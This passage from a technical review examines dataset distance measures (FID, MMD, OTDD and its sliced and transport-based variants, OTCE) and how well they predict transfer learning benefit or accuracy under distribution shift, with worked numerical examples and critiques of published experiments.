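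The experiments with removed classes and duplicated photographs are more informative about missing data. FID rose from 0.76 when the 50,000 photographs came from all 1,000 classes to 7.80 with 500 classes, 17.66 with 250 and 35.46 with 100. Sample size can't explain this rise, so FID is clearly sensitive to missing classes.

A set containing five copies each of 10,000 photographs had an FID of 3.47. Copying every photograph equally often leaves the mean unchanged and the covariance almost unchanged, so the 10,000 photographs alone would score about the same. A generator that had memorised these photographs and could produce only them would also score about 3.47, which is better than the 6.67 of BigGAN, an older image generator. FID is therefore insensitive to the loss of individual images as long as the remaining ones have the same mean and covariance.

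### Correcting for sample size

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. It also constructs cases where the estimate usually ranks two distributions in the wrong order, even when the samples from both are the same size. Such errors are much easier to produce when the sample sizes differ.

A common correction extrapolates the trend in the table above to an infinite sample. As *ArtFID* (2022) describes it, one computes FID on several subsets of at least 5,000 images, fits a line to the scores against 1/N, and takes the line's value at 1/N = 0. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) introduced the method and found that the scores fit a line very well.

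The straight-line correction fails for small samples. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) tested it on groups of patients with far fewer images than the 2,048 features. With 150 images, the correction closed only 36% of the gap to the score from the group's full sample. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) explains that the usual estimate is heavily biased when the number of samples is far below the square of the number of features, which is about 4.2 million for Inception. It proposes combining estimates from several sample sizes to cancel more of the error than a straight line can.

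The junction team has only a few hundred recordings and should therefore avoid a Fréchet distance on thousands of features. The bias would be much smaller with the 32 features that Westny and colleagues used, since the covariance matrix would then have only 528 distinct entries.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD starts from a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that says how similar two points are. A popular choice is the Gaussian kernel:

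*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*h*²)

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly it falls.

Every such kernel corresponds to a feature space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which *k*(*x*, *y*) is the inner product of the two points. MMD is the distance between the average positions of the two datasets in that space. Nobody has to compute those positions, because the squared distance depends only on average similarities:

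MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

The first average is over pairs of points from the first dataset, the second over pairs from the second dataset, and the third over pairs with one point from each. If the datasets come from the same distribution, points are as similar across datasets as within them, and the terms cancel.

The usual sample estimate leaves out pairs that match a point with itself, which makes it unbiased (correct on average at any sample size). It can be slightly negative when the datasets are very similar. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies this estimate to Inception features, and Wu gives the lack of bias as one reason researchers proposed KID as an alternative to FID.

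### What the bandwidth hides

Let one dataset be {0, 1} and the other {3, 4}. With a bandwidth of 1, the similarity within each dataset is 0.607 and the average similarity between them is 0.039, so MMD² = 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039 ≈ 1.13. Other bandwidths give very different results for the same four points:

| Bandwidth | Similarity within each dataset | Average similarity between them | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
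| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.039 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.954 | 0.08 |

With a very small bandwidth, every point is dissimilar to every other, even within its own dataset, so the estimate doesn't reflect differences between the datasets. With a very large one, all points are similar, and the estimate is approximately the squared gap between the means divided by the squared bandwidth, here 9/100. Differences in shape then have little effect. MMD values computed with different kernels or bandwidths are therefore not comparable.

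The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which guarantees that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A linear kernel, *k*(*x*, *y*) = *x*·*y*, lacks this property because it compares only the means. A quadratic kernel adds the covariances but, like the Fréchet distance, can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and covariance.

The guarantee does not cover how far above zero MMD will be. For the two pentagons, treated as complete distributions, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5 gives an MMD² of about 0.10, while a bandwidth of 10 gives less than a millionth. Both values are above zero, but with random samples from such distributions, the second would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

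This affects CMMD, which *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) describes as the MMD between features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10. If the feature vectors have length 1, as is common with CLIP, no two are more than 2 apart, so all similarities lie between 0.98 and 1. The score is then nearly proportional to the squared distance between the average vectors. It detects little beyond a difference in means, although a Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference between distributions.

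### More features, weaker tests

MMD can also be used to test whether two datasets come from the same distribution. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) showed that power falls as the number of features grows, if the KL divergence between the distributions stays the same.

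For example, two Gaussian distributions might have standard deviation 1 in every feature and means that differ by 1 in the first feature only. Adding more features that have the same distribution in both doesn't change the KL divergence, but it reduces MMD². With the bandwidth set to the typical distance between points, MMD² falls from about 0.17 with one feature to 0.003 with 100 and 0.00015 with 2,048. This happens because the extra features increase the distances between all points, so the difference in the first feature has less effect. Random variation in the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly, so the difference becomes harder to detect. With the bandwidth fixed at 1, MMD² is practically zero at 100 features.

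Larger samples can offset the test's loss of power when there are many features. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, found that when the number of features and the number of samples grow together, the relation between them determines which differences the test can detect, from gaps in the means to subtler differences in shape. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, showed that a rescaled version of the test can still detect differences when the number of features is moderately high. Even a difference that the test has little power to detect may harm a model that relies heavily on the one feature that changed.

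### Which network supplies the features

Inception-v3 learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, so its features may leave out anything that this task doesn't need.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, fine-tuned several copies of one image generator, each to reduce the Fréchet distance on a different network's features. They scored each copy with FID and with an average over six networks. Raw scores can differ by orders of magnitude between networks, so before averaging they divided each score by that of 50,000 real validation photographs on the same network.

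| Features used in further training | FID | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| (real validation photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 |

FID and the six-network average rank the four retrained versions in exactly opposite order. The version trained on Inception features is closer to the training photographs than real validation photographs are when measured by FID, but nearly 11 times as far away as the validation photographs when measured by the six-network average.

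The average favours the retrained versions somewhat, because each network used in training is also one of the six. But CLIP, which none of these versions used in training, ranks the four in the same order. Yang and colleagues also judged that the versions trained on the newer networks drew objects with better structure. The 17 people in their preference study compared generators trained on three networks at once with the original generators and with real photographs, so the study didn't test that judgment. The best of the generators trained on three networks had an FID of 0.77, but people preferred the real photographs, even though their FID was worse, at 1.68.

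In a stress test, Yang and colleagues optimised a generator heavily for good scores on Inception features. Its FID was 2.09, which many published generators would match. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and the average ratio rose to 50.66.

Rankings can also reverse between feature networks for generators that were not trained to lower a Fréchet distance. In the benchmark by Vashist and colleagues, RAR-XL has a better FID than DiT-XL/2 (1.19 against 1.92) but a much worse Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features (263 against 109). Different versions of the same network can also give different scores. *GPIC* (2026) found that DINOv2 models with registers, extra inputs that reduce artefacts in the features, consistently give lower scores than the same models without them.

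Changing the network doesn't always change the conclusion. *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) repeated its FID comparisons with CLIP features and got largely consistent results. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that the behaviour of FID depends on the reference dataset, even when DINOv2 replaces Inception or MMD replaces the Fréchet distance.

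The network matters so much partly because a few directions in feature space can dominate the score. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) broke down by direction the FID between real photographs and images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. One direction accounted for 24.0% of the score, and three of the 2,048 accounted for 30.3%. If the model a developer wants to transfer does not use those directions, much of the distance is irrelevant to its performance.

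A direct way to compare networks is to use each one's scores to choose training data and then train a model on it. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) did this for classifiers of skin conditions. The Fréchet distance selected different image generator settings with Inception features than with DINOv2 features. The classifiers were scored from 0 to 1, with missed cases penalised more than false alarms. Swin-B scored 0.511 with the images selected using Inception, 0.485 with those selected using DINOv2 and 0.475 with randomly chosen ones. With a second classifier, ResNet-50, the results for the Inception and DINOv2 selections were too close to separate.

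So the older network's features led to the better choice here, although they were supposed to be weaker. But the experiment compares only two generator settings, so either network's features could have led to the better one by luck, no matter how many times the researchers repeated the training.

### A test of MMD on retrieval

*Evaluating Transferability in Retrieval Tasks* (Dai, Raffiee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the distance between datasets predicts transfer in retrieval. A retrieval model has to find the items relevant to a query, such as other photographs of the same bird species.

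They measured transfer much as Alvarez-Melis and Fusi did, by the relative fall in error compared with training on the target alone:

gain = (R_pre − R_scratch) / (1 − R_scratch)

Here R_scratch is the performance (for instance, the recall) of a model trained only on the target, and R_pre is the performance of a model trained on the source first. If pre-training raises recall from 0.6 to 0.8, the gain is 0.5.

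Dai and colleagues always used ImageNet as the source. Their paper lists seven image datasets as possible targets, covering birds, cars, dogs, products sold online, house numbers and two collections of small everyday images. They computed the distance in two ways. The standard version treats every image as a separate point. Their own version first averages the features of all the items relevant to each query, then compares the source's averages with the target's. They tried both versions with MMD and with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is related to the one behind the Fréchet formula.

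With the averaged features, both distances had a significant Pearson correlation with the gain from pre-training. Since both worked, the averaging may matter more than the use of MMD. Averaging removes variation within each group of images, such as the background behind a bird, and keeps the differences between groups. But it requires knowing which target items belong together, so it can't be used on an unlabelled target.

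With at most seven targets, the result is imprecise. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.99. One unusual target, such as the house numbers, could also produce much of the correlation.

The paper's main table reports rank correlations between 0.52 and 1.00, but these measure how well an MMD between relevant and irrelevant items predicts which of several pre-trained models will do best on one dataset. The results also depended on the kernel. A linear kernel separated relevant from irrelevant items best on the car photographs, while a Gaussian kernel usually did best on a collection of medical texts. One of the ways Dai and colleagues suggest for choosing a kernel is to check its correlation with known results, which a developer doesn't have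 before training.

ImageNet was the only source, so the study can show which targets gain most from pre-training on it, but not which source the junction team should choose.

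## The optimal transport dataset distance

The Fréchet distance and MMD ignore labels, and the Chamfer distance can match points by label only if both datasets have the same classes. In *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed a distance that uses labels even when the datasets share no classes, such as when one contains digits and the other clothes.

### Matching points at the lowest cost

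Suppose three road users in a source dataset travel at 20, 30 and 50 km/h, and three in the target travel at 25, 40 and 50 km/h. Optimal transport pairs each source speed with a target speed to minimize the total change. The best pairing is 20 with 25, 30 with 40, and 50 with 50, which gives an average change of 5 km/h.

The target speed closest to 30 is 25, but the best pairing already uses 25 for the road user at 20 km/h. The Chamfer distance would match both speeds to 25. Optimal transport doesn't allow this, so its distance depends on how often each point occurs. For example, the sets {0, 0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1, 1} have a Chamfer distance of zero, but turning one into the other means moving two of the four points by one unit, an average of 0.5 per point.

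Each dataset has a total weight of one, whatever its size, and a point's weight can be split. Turning {0, 6} into {0, 3, 6} leaves a third of the total weight at each source point and moves a sixth from each to the point at 3. The transport cost is 2 × (1/6) × 3 = 1.

Let π_ij be the weight that a plan moves from source point *x*_i to target point *y*_j. The *p*-Wasserstein distance is

W_p = (min Σ π_ij *d*(*x*_i, *y*_j)^*p*)^(1/*p*)

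where *d* is the distance between two points, and the minimum is over all plans that empty every source point and fill every target point exactly. In the example with three road users, W₁ is 5 km/h. W₂ is about 6.5 km/h, because squaring gives long moves more weight.

The Wasserstein distance also measures how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then always 1. If every car in the target drives at 30 km/h, a source where every car drives at 31 is at distance 1, and one where every car drives at 130 is at distance 100.

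For numbers on a line, finding the best plan only requires sorting both datasets and pairing them in order. With more features, the computation time grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. To save time, researchers often use entropic smoothing, which adds a penalty of strength ε for plans that concentrate their weight on a few pairs. The Sinkhorn algorithm can then find the best plan under this penalty. It starts from a table with entries exp(−cost/ε) and alternately rescales the rows and columns until they have the required totals. Its computation time grows roughly with the square of the number of points.

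Smoothing spreads the plan's weight across more pairs of points, which can make a dataset appear to be a nonzero distance from itself. When {0, 1} is compared with itself, the exact plan moves nothing, while the smoothed plan with ε = 1 moves 27% of the weight to the other point. With ε = 0.1, it moves less than 0.01%, but very small values of ε can make the algorithm numerically unstable. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects the bias by subtracting half the smoothed cost of matching each dataset with itself.

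### Giving labels a distance

To apply optimal transport to labelled data, one needs a cost for matching two labelled points, and there is no obvious distance between the labels "shirt" and "7". Alvarez-Melis and Fusi solve this by representing each label by the points that carry it. Their method has four steps:

1. For each label *y* in each dataset, collect the features of all points with that label. Call this collection α_y.
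2. Compute the Wasserstein distance between every source collection and every target collection.
3. Set the cost of matching a source point (*x*, *y*) with a target point (*x*′, *y*′) to ‖*x* − *x*′‖^*p* + W_p(α_y, α_y′)^*p*.
4. Find the plan that matches the two datasets at the lowest total cost.

The result is the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD). The label distance has the same units as the feature distance, so the two can be added without choosing a conversion factor.

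The temperature lists from Bergen and Seville show what the labels add. Suppose both lists contain 10, 20 and 30 degrees. The person from Bergen calls only 10 degrees cool, while the person from Seville calls both 10 and 20 cool. With *p* = 1, the cheapest plan matches each temperature with itself:

| Temperature | Bergen label | Seville label | Feature cost | Label cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cool | cool | 0 | 5 |
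| 20 | warm | cool | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | warm | warm | 0 | 5 |

The label cost in the first row is 5 because Bergen's "cool" is {10} and Seville's is {10, 20}, so half the weight has to move 10 degrees. The OTDD is the average cost, about 6.7, so it detects the concept shift that distances based only on inputs miss.

OTDD needs class labels for the target dataset. The team at the junction predicts positions in metres, so it could use the plain Wasserstein distance between traffic scenes but not OTDD as defined here.

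Alvarez-Melis and Fusi prove that OTDD is a metric, but the proof applies to the *p*-th root of the lowest cost, and their formula omits the root. With *p* = 2, the formula gives a squared distance, which can violate the triangle inequality. Taking the root doesn't change which dataset is nearest.

### Why swapping the labels changes nothing

OTDD compares labels by the points assigned to them and ignores the labels' names. If we swap the two labels in a copy of the cat and dog photographs, the points labelled "dog" in the copy are exactly the points labelled "cat" in the original, so the Wasserstein distance between those two labels is zero. A plan that matches every photograph with its copy has zero feature cost, because the photographs are identical, and zero label cost, because both labels stand for the same set of photographs. Costs can't be negative, so this plan is optimal and the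 OTDD is zero. The same argument applies to any number of classes and any renaming.

A distance of zero makes sense for fine-tuning, because the network's features are as useful as before and only the output layer, which fine-tuning relearns anyway, has to reverse its predictions. A zero-shot model, however, would misclassify every photograph it previously got right.

All the main experiments with OTDD use fine-tuning, so they wouldn't reveal this problem. A developer who needs zero-shot transfer between datasets with the same label names could add a fixed penalty for matching points whose label names differ, which would make the distance for the swapped labels greater than zero.

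### The Gaussian shortcut

Computing the label distances exactly can be very slow. For two datasets of *n* points, the worst-case time grows as *n*⁵ log *n* with a separate label calculation for every pair of points. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi instead calculate each label distance once and store it, so comparing two datasets with ten classes each requires only 100 label distances. Each distance can still take a long time to calculate if the classes are large.

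The shortcut fits a Gaussian to the points of each label and compares labels by the Fréchet formula. For *d* features, the time for this step grows as *n*²*d* + *d*³. The Fréchet formula is a lower bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, so the shortcut gives a lower bound on the exact OTDD. The two are equal if the points of every label follow a Gaussian distribution. On samples from MNIST, the lower bound was close to the exact value, especially for larger samples. For small samples, the exact version was faster because the shortcut has to process large covariance matrices.

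The shortcut can also miss a concept shift completely. For example, two datasets can contain the same 12 points, placed at the hours on a clock face, at distance 1 from the centre. In the first, the even hours have label A and the odd hours label B. In the second, 12, 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 o'clock have label A and the rest label B. Every class in both datasets has its average at the centre and the same spread in all directions, so the Gaussian version gives a distance of zero. With *p* = 2, the exact version gives 0.134. A model that has learned the first labelling perfectly gets half the points wrong under the second, even if the two labels are swapped.

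Alvarez-Melis and Fusi recommend checking whether the Gaussian assumption is realistic for the data. They also suggest testing the smoothing strength on identical or nearly identical datasets, whose distance should be close to zero.

### The transfer experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested whether pre-training helped more when the distance between datasets was smaller. If so, the correlations below, taken from the published version of the paper, should be negative.

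| Source and target | Network | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and related datasets | LeNet-5 | 16 pairs | −0.59 |
| Altered MNIST to USPS | LeNet-5 | 11 versions | −0.85 |
| Altered Tiny-ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | about 11 versions | −0.74 |
| Text datasets | BERT | 42 pairs | −0.59 |

The first experiment used five collections of small greyscale images: two of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), one of letters (EMNIST), one of Japanese characters (KMNIST) and one of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Alvarez-Melis and Fusi trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on the source dataset, then froze its lower layers and retrained the top three on the target. EMNIST was the closest dataset to MNIST and the best source for it, even though it contains letters and USPS, like MNIST, contains digits.

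The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only sixteen pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.84 to −0.13, and they aren't independent because they are drawn from the same five datasets. USPS is never a source in these pairs.

Simpler versions of the distance had much weaker correlations: −0.15 without labels, −0.28 without features, and −0.16 with only the average of each class. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi conclude that the distance needs features, labels and the spread of each class. But the plots for the simpler versions include four extra pairs, with USPS as the source, which could explain some of the gap.

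In the second experiment, the source was either the original MNIST or a version with cropped, rotated or distorted images. Cropping made MNIST a better source for USPS, and most rotations made it worse. The strong correlation is less surprising because six of the 11 versions are rotations by fixed angles, from 30 to 180 degrees. Many distances would probably place upright digits closer than rotated ones to the upright digits in USPS, and the experiment doesn't test whether OTDD does better than a simple baseline.

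In the third experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi changed the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 78.5% to 80.25%, a difference of less than two percentage points between the worst and best versions. They also discarded cases where accuracy varied too much between runs, which may have strengthened the correlation.

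The text experiment used seven datasets of news, encyclopaedia entries, questions and reviews. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi computed the distances from vectors that BERT, a language model, produced for each text. They then fine-tuned BERT on all the source data, and then on 100 examples per class from the target. Training on the source first often increased the error sharply, so avoiding a bad source mattered at least as much as finding a good one. The seven datasets are less varied than they seem, because the Yelp and Amazon reviews each appear twice, once with five-star ratings and once with positive or negative labels.

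The paper's formula for transfer performance has the wrong sign for these results:

*T* = 100 × (error after transfer − error without transfer) / error without transfer

If pre-training cuts the error from 10% to 6%, the printed formula gives −40, but the text and the plots describe the quantity as a relative drop in error, which would be +40. A useful distance would correlate positively with *T* as printed. The reported correlations are negative, so the plots presumably show the drop. The first version of *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* has the same mismatch. The denominator may also differ from the printed one, because the axis for altered MNIST extends to 150%, and an error can't fall by more than 100% of its starting value.

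### Model, size and direction

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately left the model and the loss out of the distance, so that it could be computed once and used for every model. Every model therefore gets the same forecast. If someone turns all the target digits upside down, for example, the distance changes by the same amount whichever network is used, even though a network that recognises only upright digits would do worse and one that recognises digits at any angle would not.

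The distance is also not fully independent of models, since the features often come from one. In the text experiment, BERT supplied the features and was also the network being fine-tuned. *Which Model to Transfer?*, a 2024 survey, describes a bound by Mehra and colleagues that explicitly accounts for the model. It combines a Wasserstein distance, the conditional entropy between the two sets of labels, and the source classifier's loss on the source task.

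The distance doesn't account for the size of a source. Each dataset has a total weight of one, so copying every example leaves the distance unchanged, and a thousand photographs from one camera are in principle as close to the target as a million from the same camera. A model trained on the million will usually be better. Small samples, however, tend to inflate the distance, as they do with the Chamfer distance. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi found that the distance approached a fixed value as samples grew, and that it varied more with small samples of USPS. After comparing equally large samples from each candidate source, a team should consider the full size of each source separately.

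OTDD is the same in both directions, although transfer performance depends on which dataset is the source. The 16 pairs in the first experiment therefore have only ten different distances, and the 42 text pairs have 21. OTDD can't reflect whatever makes MNIST a better source for KMNIST than KMNIST is for MNIST.

### Measuring how well labels predict each other

Tan, Li and Huang (2021), in *OTCE*, argue that a measure of transferability should not be symmetric. To compute their score, they pass both datasets through the source model's feature extractor and use optimal transport to find the smoothed plan that matches the features at the lowest transport cost. From this plan they compute the transport cost, which measures the difference between the inputs, and the conditional entropy H(Y_t | Y_s), which measures how uncertain a target label remains given the label of the matching source point.

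Suppose both datasets contain the same photographs of five breeds of dog and five breeds of cat, in equal numbers. The source labels are the breeds, and the target labels are "dog" and "cat". If the plan matches each photograph with itself, the breed determines the species, so the conditional entropy is 0. With source and target swapped, knowing the species leaves five equally likely breeds, so the entropy is ln 5, about 1.61. This difference fits the intuition that a model trained to tell breeds apart can easily learn to tell cats from dogs. OTDD gives the same distance in both directions. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" still changes neither entropy, because it doesn't affect how well one label predicts the other.

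The final score is a weighted sum of the two numbers. Tan and colleagues set the weights by retraining the source model on some auxiliary tasks from the target and fitting to the measured accuracies. They tested the score on DomainNet, a collection of clip art, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. They trained one model on each style and transferred it to 100 tasks in each of the other styles, 2,000 transfers in all. LEEP, an earlier score, uses the source model's predictions for the target data. The correlations with accuracy below are averages over the five source styles, and the figures for conditional entropy alone are from the supplement to *OTCE*.

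| Target tasks | Full score | Conditional entropy alone | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 classes | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| always 50 classes | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Much of the high correlation in the first row comes from the number of classes, because a task with 100 classes is harder than one with ten, whatever the source. The second row removes that difference, and the correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.58. The Wasserstein cost, the only part of the score that is a distance between datasets, adds little to the conditional entropy in either row.

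Tan and colleagues also tested how often each score picked the best of four source models, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Their score succeeded in 86.4% of cases, compared with 67.5% for NCE, which uses conditional entropy without optimal transport, and 52.2% for LEEP. The advantage over NCE comes entirely from tasks with quick drawings as the target, where their score succeeded 97.8% of the time and NCE 2.2%. Over the other four targets, their score averaged 83.6% and NCE 83.9%. Tan and colleagues also fitted their score's weights to measured accuracies on a tenth of the target tasks, which the other scores did not use.

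The fitting is slow. A follow-up paper, *Transferability-Guided Cross-Domain Cross-Task Transfer Learning* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reports that the original score takes 43 minutes for a pair of tasks. It proposes a version that drops the auxiliary tasks and uses only the conditional entropy, which takes 9.32 seconds. A second version adds OTDD's label distance to the matching cost and takes 10.78 seconds.

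They illustrate the benefit of the label distance with two invented source models that reach 78% and 99% accuracy on the target. Matching on features alone gives the worse model the higher score (−0.47 against −0.50). With the label distance, the better model scores higher (−0.10 against −0.17).

### Faster versions of OTDD

Comparing many datasets with OTDD requires solving a transport problem for every pair. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Task Embedding for Measuring Task Similarities*, solve only one per dataset. They first turn each label into a short vector, so that distances between the vectors approximate the Wasserstein distances between labels. They attach this vector to the features of every point with that label. They then match each dataset with one fixed reference dataset and record how each reference point has to move. These movements form a vector for the dataset,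 and the ordinary distance between two such vectors approximates OTDD. For the 24 driving datasets, this would take 24 transport problems instead of 276.

On five MNIST-like datasets, the approximation had a correlation of 0.91 with OTDD. Liu and colleagues found that it also correlated significantly with the benefit of pre-training, both on those datasets and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, each randomly divided into ten tasks. They measured this benefit by comparing a pre-trained network with a randomly initialized one, retraining only the last layer of each. Almost any pre-training should beat random features, so the results don't show when a source helps more than training fully on the target. Networks also tended to forget more of what they had learned when they moved on to a more distant task.

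Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, avoid the search for a plan altogether by reducing everything to numbers on a line. Their sliced OTDD works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction and project every point onto it, which turns its features into one number.
2. Summarise each label by averages over its projected points, such as the mean and the mean square.
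3. Combine a point's own number with those of its label, using random weights, so that each labelled point becomes a single number.
4. Sort the numbers from both datasets and compare them in order.
5. Repeat with thousands of random directions and average the results.

The sliced version's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of points and doesn't depend on the number of classes. On the researchers' computer, it handled all of MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the other versions ran out of memory with datasets of more than about 30,000 points. It can still be slow. In an experiment with altered versions of Tiny-ImageNet, it took about 15 hours with 50,000 points per dataset, and exact OTDD took about 21 hours with 5,000. Training a small network on each candidate dataset could take less time.

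*Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes another sliced distance, which followed OTDD more closely than the sliced OTDD did across 100 divisions of datasets. This closer match makes it a better predictor of transfer only if OTDD itself predicts transfer well.

### Repeating the experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested their sliced version by repeating three of the original transfer experiments and comparing it with exact OTDD. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation because two of the three experiments measure transfer differently. All the correlations had the expected sign.

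| Experiment | OTDD, original paper | OTDD, repeated | Sliced OTDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and related datasets | 0.59 | about 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Text datasets | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Altered Tiny-ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The sliced version did as well as exact OTDD, or nearly so, and on text it took about a tenth of the time. But OTDD did worse than in the original paper in the two experiments that compare different datasets, and came close to the original result only in the experiment on altered versions of one source. Part of the reason may be that Nguyen and colleagues measured transfer by the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between full training on the target and transfer. This gap depends more on how hard the target is than a relative drop in error does.

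In *RADAR*, Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) tested the sliced OTDD on newer networks and larger datasets. They asked which extra data would help most if added to the target's own training data. Their ten settings covered photographs and artwork in various styles, and reviews and other texts in up to eight languages. The features came from two image networks and two text networks. In each setting, they compared the sliced OTDD with a simple baseline, the distance between the datasets' average feature vectors.

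The sliced OTDD predicted the benefit less well than the baseline in seven of the ten settings. These included all four text settings, where its correlation was worse by 0.06 to 0.20. In the other three settings, all with images, its correlation was better by 0.24 to 0.38. In the setting where it had its largest advantage, every measure in the study beat the baseline by at least 0.27, so the baseline was unusually poor there.

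Cadet and colleagues were promoting their own measure, and they tested only the sliced approximation. They also required every dataset to contain the same classes, whereas OTDD was designed for datasets whose classes differ. Still, a developer choosing among sources with the same classes should compute the distance between averages first, because it takes seconds and was the better guide in most of these settings.

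## Predicting accuracy on shifted image test sets

A hospital that wants to use an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere needs to know whether the classifier is accurate enough for its own patients. The hospital has the classifier, its accuracy on labelled source data, and thousands of the hospital's own unlabelled images. The task is to predict the classifier's accuracy on those images.

*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) proposed predicting accuracy on shifted image test sets by fitting a line from dataset distance to accuracy on labelled test sets.

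### Fitting a line to synthetic test sets

Fitting such a line takes many labelled test sets with the same classes as the training data. Few exist, so Deng and Zheng made their own. They trained a network to recognise 12 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Then they put objects from other COCO photographs on new backgrounds and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or a shift in colour. The objects kept their labels, so the network's accuracy could be measured on each altered set. They made 1,600 sets this way, and 3,000 more from MNIST for a digit classifier.

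For each set, they computed the Fréchet distance to the training data on features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. The Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both photographs and digits. They fitted a line to the synthetic sets and used it to predict accuracy on five real datasets. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the mean of the features, and a compressed covariance of the features.

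| Test set | Actual accuracy | Line on Fréchet distance | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| PASCAL (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |

For the three collections of photographs, the line predicts accuracies in exactly the reverse of the true order. Caltech is the farthest from COCO and has the highest accuracy. Deng and Zheng explain that its photographs show prominent objects against plain backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very different from COCO's cluttered scenes. The distance grows when a test set is either unusually hard or unusually easy.

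The neural network did better, perhaps because some of its synthetic training sets had plain backgrounds too. Its root-mean-square error on the photographs was 3.0 points. Predicting 89% for all three collections would have done equally well, though nobody could have known in advance to choose that number.

The method assumes that the synthetic changes resemble the real ones. Deng and Zheng point out that it would still predict an accuracy for a test set with entirely different classes, and the prediction would be wrong. Even when the classes matched, the typical error in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) was as low as 1.28 points on synthetic versions of CIFAR-10 but always above 7 points on a real test set.

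### Twelve networks and six natural shifts

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether a line fitted to synthetic shifts works on natural ones. They used 12 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to networks trained to withstand image corruption. For each network and distance measure, they fitted a line predicting the drop in accuracy from the distance, using 11 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and JPEG compression. They then used these lines to predict the drop on six natural test sets. Three were versions of ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's original collection process. The others contained video frames, sketches, and renditions such as paintings and toys.

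They compared the distances with measures based on confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to every class, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If a classifier's average confidence on new images is 70%, the simplest estimate of its accuracy is 70%. But networks tend to be overconfident, so this estimate is usually too high. The difference of confidences instead measures how far average confidence falls from the source to the target.

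For example, suppose a network is 76% accurate on ImageNet with an average confidence of 82%, and its average confidence on a new test set is 70%. Average confidence alone predicts an accuracy of 70%. Subtracting the 12-point drop in confidence from the ImageNet accuracy predicts 76 − 12 = 64%. If accuracy on the corrupted images fell by 1.5 points for every point drop in confidence, a fitted line would predict 58%.

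The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over the networks. Where the paper's main text and supplement differ slightly, the figures are from the main text.

| Method | Eight other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop in accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
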